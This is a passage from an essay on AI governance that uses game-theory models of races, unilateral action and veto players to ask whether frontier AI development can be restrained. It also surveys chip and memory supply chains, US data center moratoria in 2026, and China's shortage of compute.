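Congress is a less clear case. The House never voted on its 11 bills, and the Senate never voted on the three that Paul and Cruz blocked, so nobody knows which of them had majority support. For any bill that did, the people who controlled the schedule stopped a restriction that a simpler legislature would have passed. If most members privately opposed a bill, the veto points only spared them from opposing it publicly.

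Having many veto points also makes it more expensive to lobby for a law than against one. A company that wants a federal law has to win over committee chairs, leaders, 60 senators and the president, while one that wants to stop it may need to persuade only a chair or the Speaker. With AI companies and their critics now both spending heavily, this helps whichever side is content with existing law. In 2025, the companies that supported preemption were on the more expensive side because they wanted a new law.

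## When one actor is enough to proceed and one is enough to block

A company that wants a federal AI law has to win over most of Congress, but it can start a training run without anyone's vote. More generally, any capable actor can continue alone, while restraint needs nearly all of them to agree (Premises 3 and 4). This difference has many consequences that hold for any number of capable actors.

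### The largest effort, the smallest or the sum

Many things that a group shares depend on the total effort of its members. In cutting carbon emissions, for example, every ton counts, whichever country cuts it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure and one success is enough. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest effort counts, just as the strength of a chain depends on its weakest link.

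The AI frontier follows the best-shot rule, because the most advanced developer sets it. A worldwide limit on capability follows the weakest-link rule, because a single developer can break it. If four companies stop at some level and a fifth continues, the world has AI as capable as the fifth company's.

Hirshleifer found that groups fall less far short of the effort they need under the weakest-link rule than in the ordinary case, and further short under the best-shot rule. When only the smallest effort counts, anyone who shirks loses the benefit too, but when one success is enough, people tend to wait for someone else to achieve it. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed these predictions. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule explained why people are so unselfish in disasters,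 when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

This is mildly encouraging for restraint, since a government that wants a pause cannot leave it to others. But the result assumes that everyone wants the shared good. An actor that sees no need for a pause contributes nothing, and under the weakest-link rule that wastes the others' efforts.

The danger itself may grow roughly with the number of developers. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 41%. It falls to 34% if one of them stops, and to 10% if four do, so partial restraint is worth having. If the danger instead comes from the first model to pass some level, and any of the five would soon build it, stopping four of them mostly delays the danger. Premise 4 is much stronger in the second case.

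### How well-meaning actors go wrong

Even actors who all want what is best for the world can produce a bad outcome if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N actors who could each start a project that affects everyone. Each estimates the project's value to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average but contain independent random errors. If the project is in fact harmful, and p is the chance that a given actor thinks otherwise, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

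P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor wrongly proceeds is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. This happens even though none of the actors is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of actors. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

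One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

A single mistaken actor can also stop a good project when everyone has to take part. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify, and vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Some of those vetoes reflect national interests, but governments often defend them as good for everyone. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so if a treaty is worth +1 to the world and five governments must all ratify it, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again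 58%.

| Rule for five actors | A harmful project (−1) goes ahead | A good project (+1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can proceed | 58% | 0.01% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

At present, one actor is enough to proceed with AI development, and one country would be enough to block a treaty that every capable country had to ratify. If continued development is harmful and the treaty is good, both rules are likely to produce the wrong outcome. If development is good and the treaty is harmful, both work almost perfectly. The curse therefore gives someone who is confident that the danger is small no reason to favor restraint. People who are unsure can use it to see which mistake the present rules are likely to produce.

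The two problems partly overlap, because a government that underestimates the danger will probably both refuse the treaty and keep building. But each can also occur without the other. A country that could never train a frontier model might still have a vote on the treaty, and a government that ratified it might later judge the danger differently. If five governments make fresh, independent estimates at ratification and again once the treaty is in force, the chance that all five judge correctly both times is 18%.

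A majority vote does well in the table, but someone has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this flaw, since everyone voting would already have decided to build. They also ask whether an actor that intends to ignore the result should have a vote. National laws help only partly, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to permit it.

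### Do the actors err together, and do they learn from each other?

The 58% figure assumes that the actors' errors are independent, which is unrealistic for AI developers who read the same research and hire each other's staff. If the errors of the five actors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that someone wrongly proceeds falls to about 41%. If their errors are identical, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single actor. Correlation also reduces the benefit of a majority vote. The majority's error rate rises from 3% to about 11% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 16% when the errors are identical.

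A laboratory that sees four competent rivals decline to take some step has reason to suspect that it has overestimated the step's value. Experienced bidders at auctions reason like this when they bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if four actors cannot communicate and a project is as likely to be good as bad, each should proceed only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. The chance that at least one of them wrongly starts a project worth −1 then falls from 50% to about 9%, but they miss a project worth +1 about 6% of the time.

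This works only if the actors know roughly how many others there are and expect them to be just as cautious. It also assumes they want the same thing. A company competing for customers may see a rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead rather than a reason for caution.

A more basic objection is that unilateral action is usually good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues accept that universal conformity might have made history worse, although people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They argue that the curse can be real even if it has done net good by offsetting excess conformity.

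The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says people widely understand the potential harms. Frontier AI does not clearly fall inside or outside this exception, because experts disagree about whether it is extremely dangerous.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives a better way to tell when the curse matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. Society also gains from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong considers the curse serious where no such safeguards exist, and lists small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He thought future AI belonged to all three categories. Europe and several American states have since regulated AI, but they don't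 require permission for larger training runs.

### The actor who wants the most

Actors may also disagree because they want different things, and more evidence would not settle that. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) studies this problem using a form of geoengineering in which planes spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. It cites an estimated cost of about $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized economy could pay by itself. Climate policy is usually held back by free riders, who leave the expensive work to others. Weitzman worried about the free driver, a country that does as much cheap geoengineering as it likes and imposes the result on everyone. If others cannot easily reverse the cooling, the country that wants the most of it sets the level for the world.

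In his model, each unit of geoengineering above a country's preferred level harms it by λ, and each unit below harms it by 1 − λ. He suggests λ = 3/4, which makes excess three times as harmful as shortage. Suppose five countries of equal population prefer levels of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10.

| Level chosen | Total loss of the five countries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 21 |

Without rules, the country that prefers 10 sets the level, and the total loss is more than four times the minimum. Even a complete ban would do far less harm. A simple majority would choose 4, which is better but still too high given how harmful excess is.

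Weitzman proves that a supermajority rule leads to the best level. Raising the level takes at least a share λ of the votes, and lowering it takes at least 1 − λ. With λ = 3/4, four of the five countries must agree to raise the level, but only two must agree to lower it. From 0, four countries vote to move to 2. From 2, only three want to go higher and only one wants to go lower, so the level stays there. From 4, the two countries that want less can bring it back down to 2. If the countries' preferences change, the same rule will lead to the new best level.

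The proof needs strong assumptions. Every country must have the same λ, and its loss must rise linearly as the level moves away from the one it prefers. Countries must be deciding only one quantity, and they must obey the result. Weitzman admitted that he had no good answer to why a country would give up its freedom to act and join such a system. A country that wants the most geoengineering and can afford it has the least reason to join, yet the system depends on its joining.

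Agreement is harder to reach on AI than on geoengineering. Weitzman thought a free-driver problem might be slightly easier to solve than cutting emissions, because countries would not first have to argue about who pays. With AI they would, because a slowdown would cost the leading companies and their home countries much more than anyone else. People also disagree about λ. Someone who thinks that delaying cures and economic growth is worse than moving too fast would set it below one-half, and the same theorem would then make it easier to speed up than to slow down. If excess is the worse error, a minority should be able to hold the others back, but at present a single developer can go ahead without that minority's agreement.

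### When fear of a rival is enough

Governments and companies also compete, and each may rush because it expects its rivals to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the popular version of this argument, that if "we" don't build advanced AI, "they" will, and that would be worse. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) says two identical rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when each does best by rushing alone, second best if both hold back, third best if both rush, and worst by holding back alone. Dasdan thinks AI plausibly fits, because a developer whose rivals hold back could capture the whole market, while one whose rivals rush has to keep up.

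In Carlsmith's example, a government that cares only about human survival faces an extinction risk of 50% if it alone rushes, 60% if only its rival does, and 10% if neither does. He doesn't say what happens if both rush, but if each is then equally likely to finish first, the risk is 55%.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 90% | 40% |
| Government rushes | 50% | 45% |

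With these figures the game is still a stag hunt. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, the government's chance of survival is 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) from holding back and 0.5q + 0.45(1 − q) from rushing. Holding back is better whenever q is above one-ninth, or about 11%, so a government that cared only about survival would need very little trust in its rival to hold back.

Real governments also care about who wins. Suppose this government values a world it leads at 1 and a world its rival leads at 0, the same as extinction. If neither rushes, they share power, which this government values somewhere between 0 and 1. The table multiplies these values by the same chances of survival.

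| Value of a shared world | Both hold back | Rush alone | Both rush | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | Deadlock |

The risk of extinction is the same in all three rows. The game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma when the value of a shared world falls below about 0.56. Below about 0.28 it becomes a deadlock, in which both sides would rather race than both hold back, so an agreement to hold back would benefit neither. Even in the first row, the government needs to be 53% sure that its rival will hold back, compared with 11% when it cared only about survival.

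These rows are based on an extreme view of defeat. If the government instead values a rival-led world at 0.2 and a shared one at 0.6, halfway between its values for the rival's victory and its own, holding back together is worth 0.54. That is more than the 0.50 from rushing alone, so the game is a stag hunt again. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about whether a race is inevitable, because one expects a rival-led world to be worse.

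*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who want to race to superintelligence should see the race as a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason to race, then a rival might go to war to stop the project, and losing control of the system would be catastrophic. Even a successful project might give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. In the paper's illustration, a state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Here too, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other side will cooperate is more than one in nine, so verification can be far from perfect.

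The argument depends on states being rational and well informed. The paper also describes a case with the opposite result, in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build.

### How large the danger has to be

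Other models examine how much danger is enough to change countries' incentives. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks are larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Their basic model assumes that exactly one country will develop the technology, so it compares fast and slow development but excludes the possibility that both countries stop.

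In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race toward superintelligence or pause, so both can stop. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. The paper measures the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, its formulas give these results.

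| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If the uncertainty about the technology doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide who wins. The thresholds also depend heavily on the 15% figure, which the paper takes from surveys with widely varying results. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly recognize the danger, which would move them down the table. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely.

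Companies that care only about profit can hold back too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows this with a model of two firms that can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a constant, slower rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing its strategy on its own. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, where the firms keep the frontier near what safety research can handle. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

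Suppose that two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms do when racing. Slowing down to keep pace with safety would cut their profit growth to 10% a year. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever they are ahead of safety, holding back together is better for them only if racing carries a risk of more than about 10% a year. That threshold is high, but it would be lower for firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else.

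Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to conflict with an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, described by Roussel and colleagues, in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely because players cut back on safety to win. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, while players in the earlier model choose once and can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Openness about what each side is building is likely to help an agreement last.

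### More rivals, and one who sees no danger

Nearly all these models have two players, and extra players make a stag hunt harder. Suppose there are five governments, and one racing rival does as much damage as in the tables above. If a shared world is worth 0.8, a government must be 53% sure that all four others will hold back. If their choices are independent, each must be about 85% likely to hold back. For governments that care only about survival, that figure is 58%.

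Carlsmith's actor who thinks the danger is imaginary is a worse problem than one who distrusts its rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development pays more in every round, whatever the other player does. Over a whole game, two players who are always safe can each expect 59 points. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 points times the chance that they don't lose everything at the end. The safe pair therefore does better only if the risk of losing everything is above about 13%. A player who puts the risk at 5% expects about 65 points if both are always unsafe, which is more than if both are always safe.

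A single determined racer can draw in governments that would all have preferred to stop, because in the survival table the best reply to a rival that is sure to rush is to rush too. The others would hold back only if they thought joining the race would make things worse, as in the last row of Roussel and colleagues' thresholds. Otherwise, to avoid a race, they have to change the racer's mind, pay it to stop, or cut off something it needs.

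## Whether frontier AI development needs many actors' cooperation

Others can stop a developer that can't be persuaded or paid to stop if it depends on something they control. Every frontier developer depends on other companies. None makes the machines that print its chips, and several rent the data centers that house them. Premise 3, that any capable actor can continue development alone, is therefore false if "alone" means without help, but it can still be true if the word means without anyone's permission, since most suppliers sell to any customer who pays.

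### From a training run back to its suppliers

The larger of the two training run sizes that Barnett mentions is 100,000 chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000, so 100,000 of them would cost about $3 billion. Nvidia has released much faster chips since the H100 came out in 2022, but researchers still measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each being the amount one H100 provides.

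The developer has to own or rent these chips. At the end of 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centers, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of the computing power they use.

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to ship 5.9 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips. None of the four manufactures its own. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes chips for all of them, and Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips.

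Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to keep data reaching it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest patterns on a chip, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them.

The finished chips go into a data center that needs land, permits, water and a great deal of electricity. Someone has to pay for all this years before it earns anything. The developer also needs staff, including some of the fairly few people who, in Barnett's view, can meaningfully advance the frontier.

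### When a supplier has a veto

A supplier can block AI development only if it can refuse to sell, it gains by refusing, and the developer could not soon find a substitute. A monopoly alone is not enough. Suppose a chip is worth $100,000 to a developer and costs $40,000 to make. A monopolist can charge almost $100,000 for it and make a profit of almost $60,000. It would refuse to sell only if it valued the harm from the developer having one more chip at more than that profit.

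The table applies this test to each input for an American developer. (The answers are rough, and "soon" means within a year or two.)

| Input | Main suppliers | Does a supplier gain by refusing? | Could the developer soon replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | No | No |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind | No | Only in small part |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | No | In part |
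| AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Occasionally, if the buyer is a rival | In part |
| Site and permits | Thousands of local governments, 50 states | Often | Usually, by going elsewhere |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Sometimes | In part, with its own gas plant |
| Capital | Large technology companies, lenders, shareholders | Only if they expect a loss | Usually |
| Staff | A small number of leading researchers | Rarely | One at a time, yes |

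The suppliers that a developer can't replace have no reason to refuse. ASML could hold up the whole industry, but it has no reason to because its business is selling these machines. Other suppliers do have a reason to refuse, but they are fairly easy to replace. If a county board turns a data center away because voters are angry about electricity bills, the developer can try another county. Premise 3 holds in this weaker form, as a fact about what suppliers want. It would stop being true if an irreplaceable supplier decided to refuse or if its government ordered it to, as export controls on sales to China already do.

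Companies seem more willing to supply their rivals than one might expect. Google competes directly with Anthropic but still sells it computing power, because the sales are profitable and Google owns part of Anthropic.

Even a refusal by ASML would take a long time to affect a training run. TSMC would keep its existing machines, although they need ASML's engineers and spare parts. Developers would still have the chips in their data centers and would receive those already on order. A refusal by the data center's operator would take effect immediately.

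Staff are the hardest case to judge. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he was back within days. They clearly had a veto over what the company did. But they threatened to follow him to Microsoft and keep building AI there, so a mass resignation would have moved the work without ending it. If most leading researchers refused to work on frontier models anywhere, they could slow development a great deal, but they would face the problem described in premise 4, since each would expect others to take the job.

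### Why these inputs are not an anticommons

Economists have a model in which a chain of suppliers like this one nearly blocks development even though nobody wants to. In a commons, such as an open pasture, many people can use a resource and none can keep the others out, so they overuse it. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described the opposite, which he called an anticommons, where many people can each keep the others out, so hardly anyone uses the resource. His main example was Moscow in the early 1990s, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the sidewalk outside. To use a shop, a tenant needed the agreement of several agencies and occupants, who each held some right over it, such as the right to lease it or to decide its use.

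James Buchanan and Yong Yoon worked out the mathematics in 2000. In a simple version, people would use 100 units of something if it were free, and one unit less for every dollar added to the total price. The quantity they use is then Q = 100 − P. Each of n holders sets its own fee, and a user has to pay all of them. A holder who raises its fee by a dollar gains about Q dollars from the remaining users, but loses its fee on the user who leaves, so it stops raising the fee once the fee equals Q. All n holders reason alike, which makes the total price nQ. Substituting this into Q = 100 − P gives

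Q = 100 / (n + 1)

| Holders whose consent a user needs | Units used | Total price | Income of all holders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $50 | $2,500 |
| 2 | 33 | $67 | $2,222 |
| 8 | 11 | $89 | $988 |

Eight separate holders charge so much that use falls to 11 units, and together they earn about 40% of what a single owner would. Everyone is worse off, though no holder meant to block anything. If a different monopolist had owned each of the eight inputs in the earlier table, frontier AI might have been a small industry.

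Frontier AI development does not need many actors' cooperation, mainly because what matters is the number of monopolists, and most of the eight inputs have competing suppliers. If Micron doubles its price, a buyer can turn to SK Hynix. ASML and TSMC come closest to being monopolists, and two monopolists would hinder development far less than eight would.

Demand also responds to price much less than in the example. AI companies have kept buying expensive chips because they expect the models to be worth far more than the chips cost, so high fees mostly move profit from developers to suppliers. And some companies own several stages of the supply chain. Google designs chips, runs data centers and trains models, so it has no reason to overcharge itself.

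Local governments also differ from the holders in the model because a data center needs only one county's consent, whereas a Moscow tenant needed every holder's. Suppose a developer approaches ten counties and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the developer will probably find a site. If it needed permission from all ten, it would have practically no chance. Having more local governments with a veto over their own land therefore makes it easier to find a site, which is the opposite of premise 1.

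Within a single county or state, however, a developer may need all of the following: a zoning decision, a grid connection, a water supply and an air permit. This resembles the situation in Moscow, where using a storefront required permission from several parties. Developers have built gas plants on site to avoid the wait for the grid, much as Moscow merchants set up street kiosks to avoid needing those permissions.

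### Counties and states that refused

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data center construction. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had started a statewide moratorium on large data centers. By then, fourteen states had considered similar bans, and Maine's had failed by one vote, according to *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (Zafar, 2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes restrictions that officials adopted before anyone had proposed a project, to give themselves time to write rules on land, water and electricity.

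In November, Loudoun County, Virginia, long the center of the American data center industry, joined them. Its supervisors paused approvals for data centers and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*).

Several reports count the AI data center projects stopped or delayed in 2026, but their figures can't be added up or read as a trend because some include delays and others only cancellations. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* covers the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second. For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that developers halted $64 billion of planned investment, and *Data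 center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) counts 16 stopped projects. In October, Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) linked its total to local opposition.

The counts above also include proposed projects, and developers have proposed far more than they will build. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the nine states whose governors or governors-elect have promised or imposed a pause hold 158.6 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity, or 41% of the national total, which implies a total of about 387 GW. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction, expects the United States to add about 100 GW across 2027 and 2028. If a developer cancels a project in one county and builds it in another, the counts still include the canceled project, even though AI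 development was only delayed.

SemiAnalysis has tried to measure how much local bans delay data centers by checking which permits each project still needs. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports the October result. About 21 GW of projects were in areas with a moratorium, and three projects totaling about 2.3 GW were likely to be late. Companies expected to open 38 GW nationwide in 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) explains that most of the exposed projects already had legal protection or would not need the missing approval until after the moratorium ended. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of a boom and may be inclined to find the boom intact, but its project-by-project check provides detail that national totals can't.

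States can do much more than counties. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. Governor Greg Abbott began restricting grid approvals there in August 2026. On September 21 the state's environmental regulator also stopped issuing permits, which held up the on-site gas plants that developers might have used instead. In October, Oregon froze its air and water permits until July 2027.

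Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until the state could pass laws to protect Texans. Thomas expected the result to prolong the pause. But the regulators started approving permits again two weeks after the vote, Foxhall (2026) reported in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*. The freeze had lasted about eight weeks. Hinojosa could bring it back when she takes office in January, and Barkin and colleagues note that a pause lasting until new rules take effect could run to late summer.

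On a rough estimate, pauses like these could leave American data center capacity at most 19% below plan at the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis puts capacity at 56 GW at the end of 2026 and expects additions of 38 GW in 2027 and 62 GW in 2028, for a total of 156 GW. Before the election, it estimated that about 30 GW of the 2028 additions were in states where a candidate wanted a pause. If all of that slipped by a year, the country would end 2028 with 126 GW, still more than twice its capacity at the end of 2026. Little of the 2027 capacity is at risk, because builders had already started on about three-quarters of it in the 20 largest states.

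A shortage of data center capacity would not necessarily stop a particular training run. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses 170 megawatts to run the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that rate, 100,000 would need about 210 megawatts, less than half of 1% of American data center capacity, and Nvidia's newer chips need less power for the same computing. Leading developers want larger clusters, along with capacity for experiments and for serving customers. But a company short of chips can serve fewer customers and keep training. Data center pauses are therefore more likely to make AI expensive and slow its spread than to stop the frontier from advancing.

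### Waiting for the grid and for investors

Grid operators and makers of electrical equipment can delay a data center without anyone deciding against it. As many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 might be late, according to the data firm Sightline Climate, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In February, up to 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. The causes of the delays included limited power, a shortage of grid equipment and local opposition.

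Similar claims about American capacity spread that spring. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces them to a Bloomberg article on the industry's reliance on Chinese electrical parts. Other outlets had retold the article in stronger terms, and the paper urges people to read the individual filings instead. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a project, since a company can announce a data center in a press release, and many announced projects with no construction were probably never going to open on time.

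A grid operator with a long queue doesn't meet the test for a veto player, because it gains nothing from the delay and developers can bypass it by building gas plants on site. Those plants still need air permits, though, and Thomas points out that state governors often control the offices that issue them, so a developer who bypasses the grid operator may need the governor's approval.

Unlike counties, investors can withdraw without a majority vote or a hearing, and from every site at once. When they retreated from AI shares in the fall of 2026, the immediate effect on development was probably small. A lower share price takes no money out of a company's accounts, but it makes raising money through new shares or loans more expensive. That does much less harm to Google or Microsoft, which can pay for data centers out of other profits, than to a developer that spends more than it earns. A retreat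 that lasted for years could slow frontier development more than all the county moratoria combined.

But investors don't coordinate on restraint. Each one leaves when it expects a loss and returns when it expects a profit. If chip or data center prices fall, whoever still has money can build more cheaply. Investors' retreat would also probably leave fewer and richer developers, which might unintentionally make it easier for them to reach an agreement.

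### China has buildings and power but few chips

American developers have plenty of chips but increasingly have to compete for sites and power, while Chinese developers have sites and power but too few chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centers. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and worked out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

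Horinger, a Chinese data center, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

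The national figures are consistent with a chip shortage in China. China has more than 24 GW of data centers of all kinds, over 40% of the American total, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). But Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China since 2022, compared with 72% in the United States.

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and together they provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's do. Huawei's main constraint is memory. About half of its chips use slower memory, probably because Huawei could not get enough of the faster kind. Another third use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or obtained through smugglers. Epoch AI expects the stockpile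 to run out this year.

Suppliers in other countries have refused to supply Chinese AI developers because their governments told them to, and the developers couldn't replace them quickly. This has made frontier development in China much harder but hasn't ended it. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot AI's best model was only 93 days behind the frontier in December 2026. Smuggled chips may have provided about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. An actor with a tenth of the world's chips can evidently stay fairly close to the leaders.

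The contrast also limits what opposition in either country can achieve, because a pause on permits in Texas or a memory shortage in China does not slow developers in the other country. Anyone trying to hold back both countries' developers through their inputs would have to control chips and memory, which both need and few companies make.

### How the dependence could shrink

As training becomes more efficient, developers will need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability. At the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, and at the fastest rate fewer than 30. At the H100 price above, the cost of those chips would fall from $3 billion to about $350 million at the slowest rate and less than $1 million at the fastest. Many more actors could then build such a model without needing a giant data center,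 a new grid connection or patient investors.

The leading developers, who use all the chips they can get, would not become independent in the same way. They will probably depend on TSMC and ASML for as long as more computing power makes better models. Others can therefore use the supply chain to constrain whoever wants to be first, but they are losing that power over developers content to arrive a few years later. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and did nothing to restrain anyone else, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years.

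Chinese chip production could also free some developers from foreign suppliers, though not soon. Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory is 73 times Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from about 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios gives about 100, so Huawei would produce roughly 1% as much computing power as Nvidia if it had only Chinese memory. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

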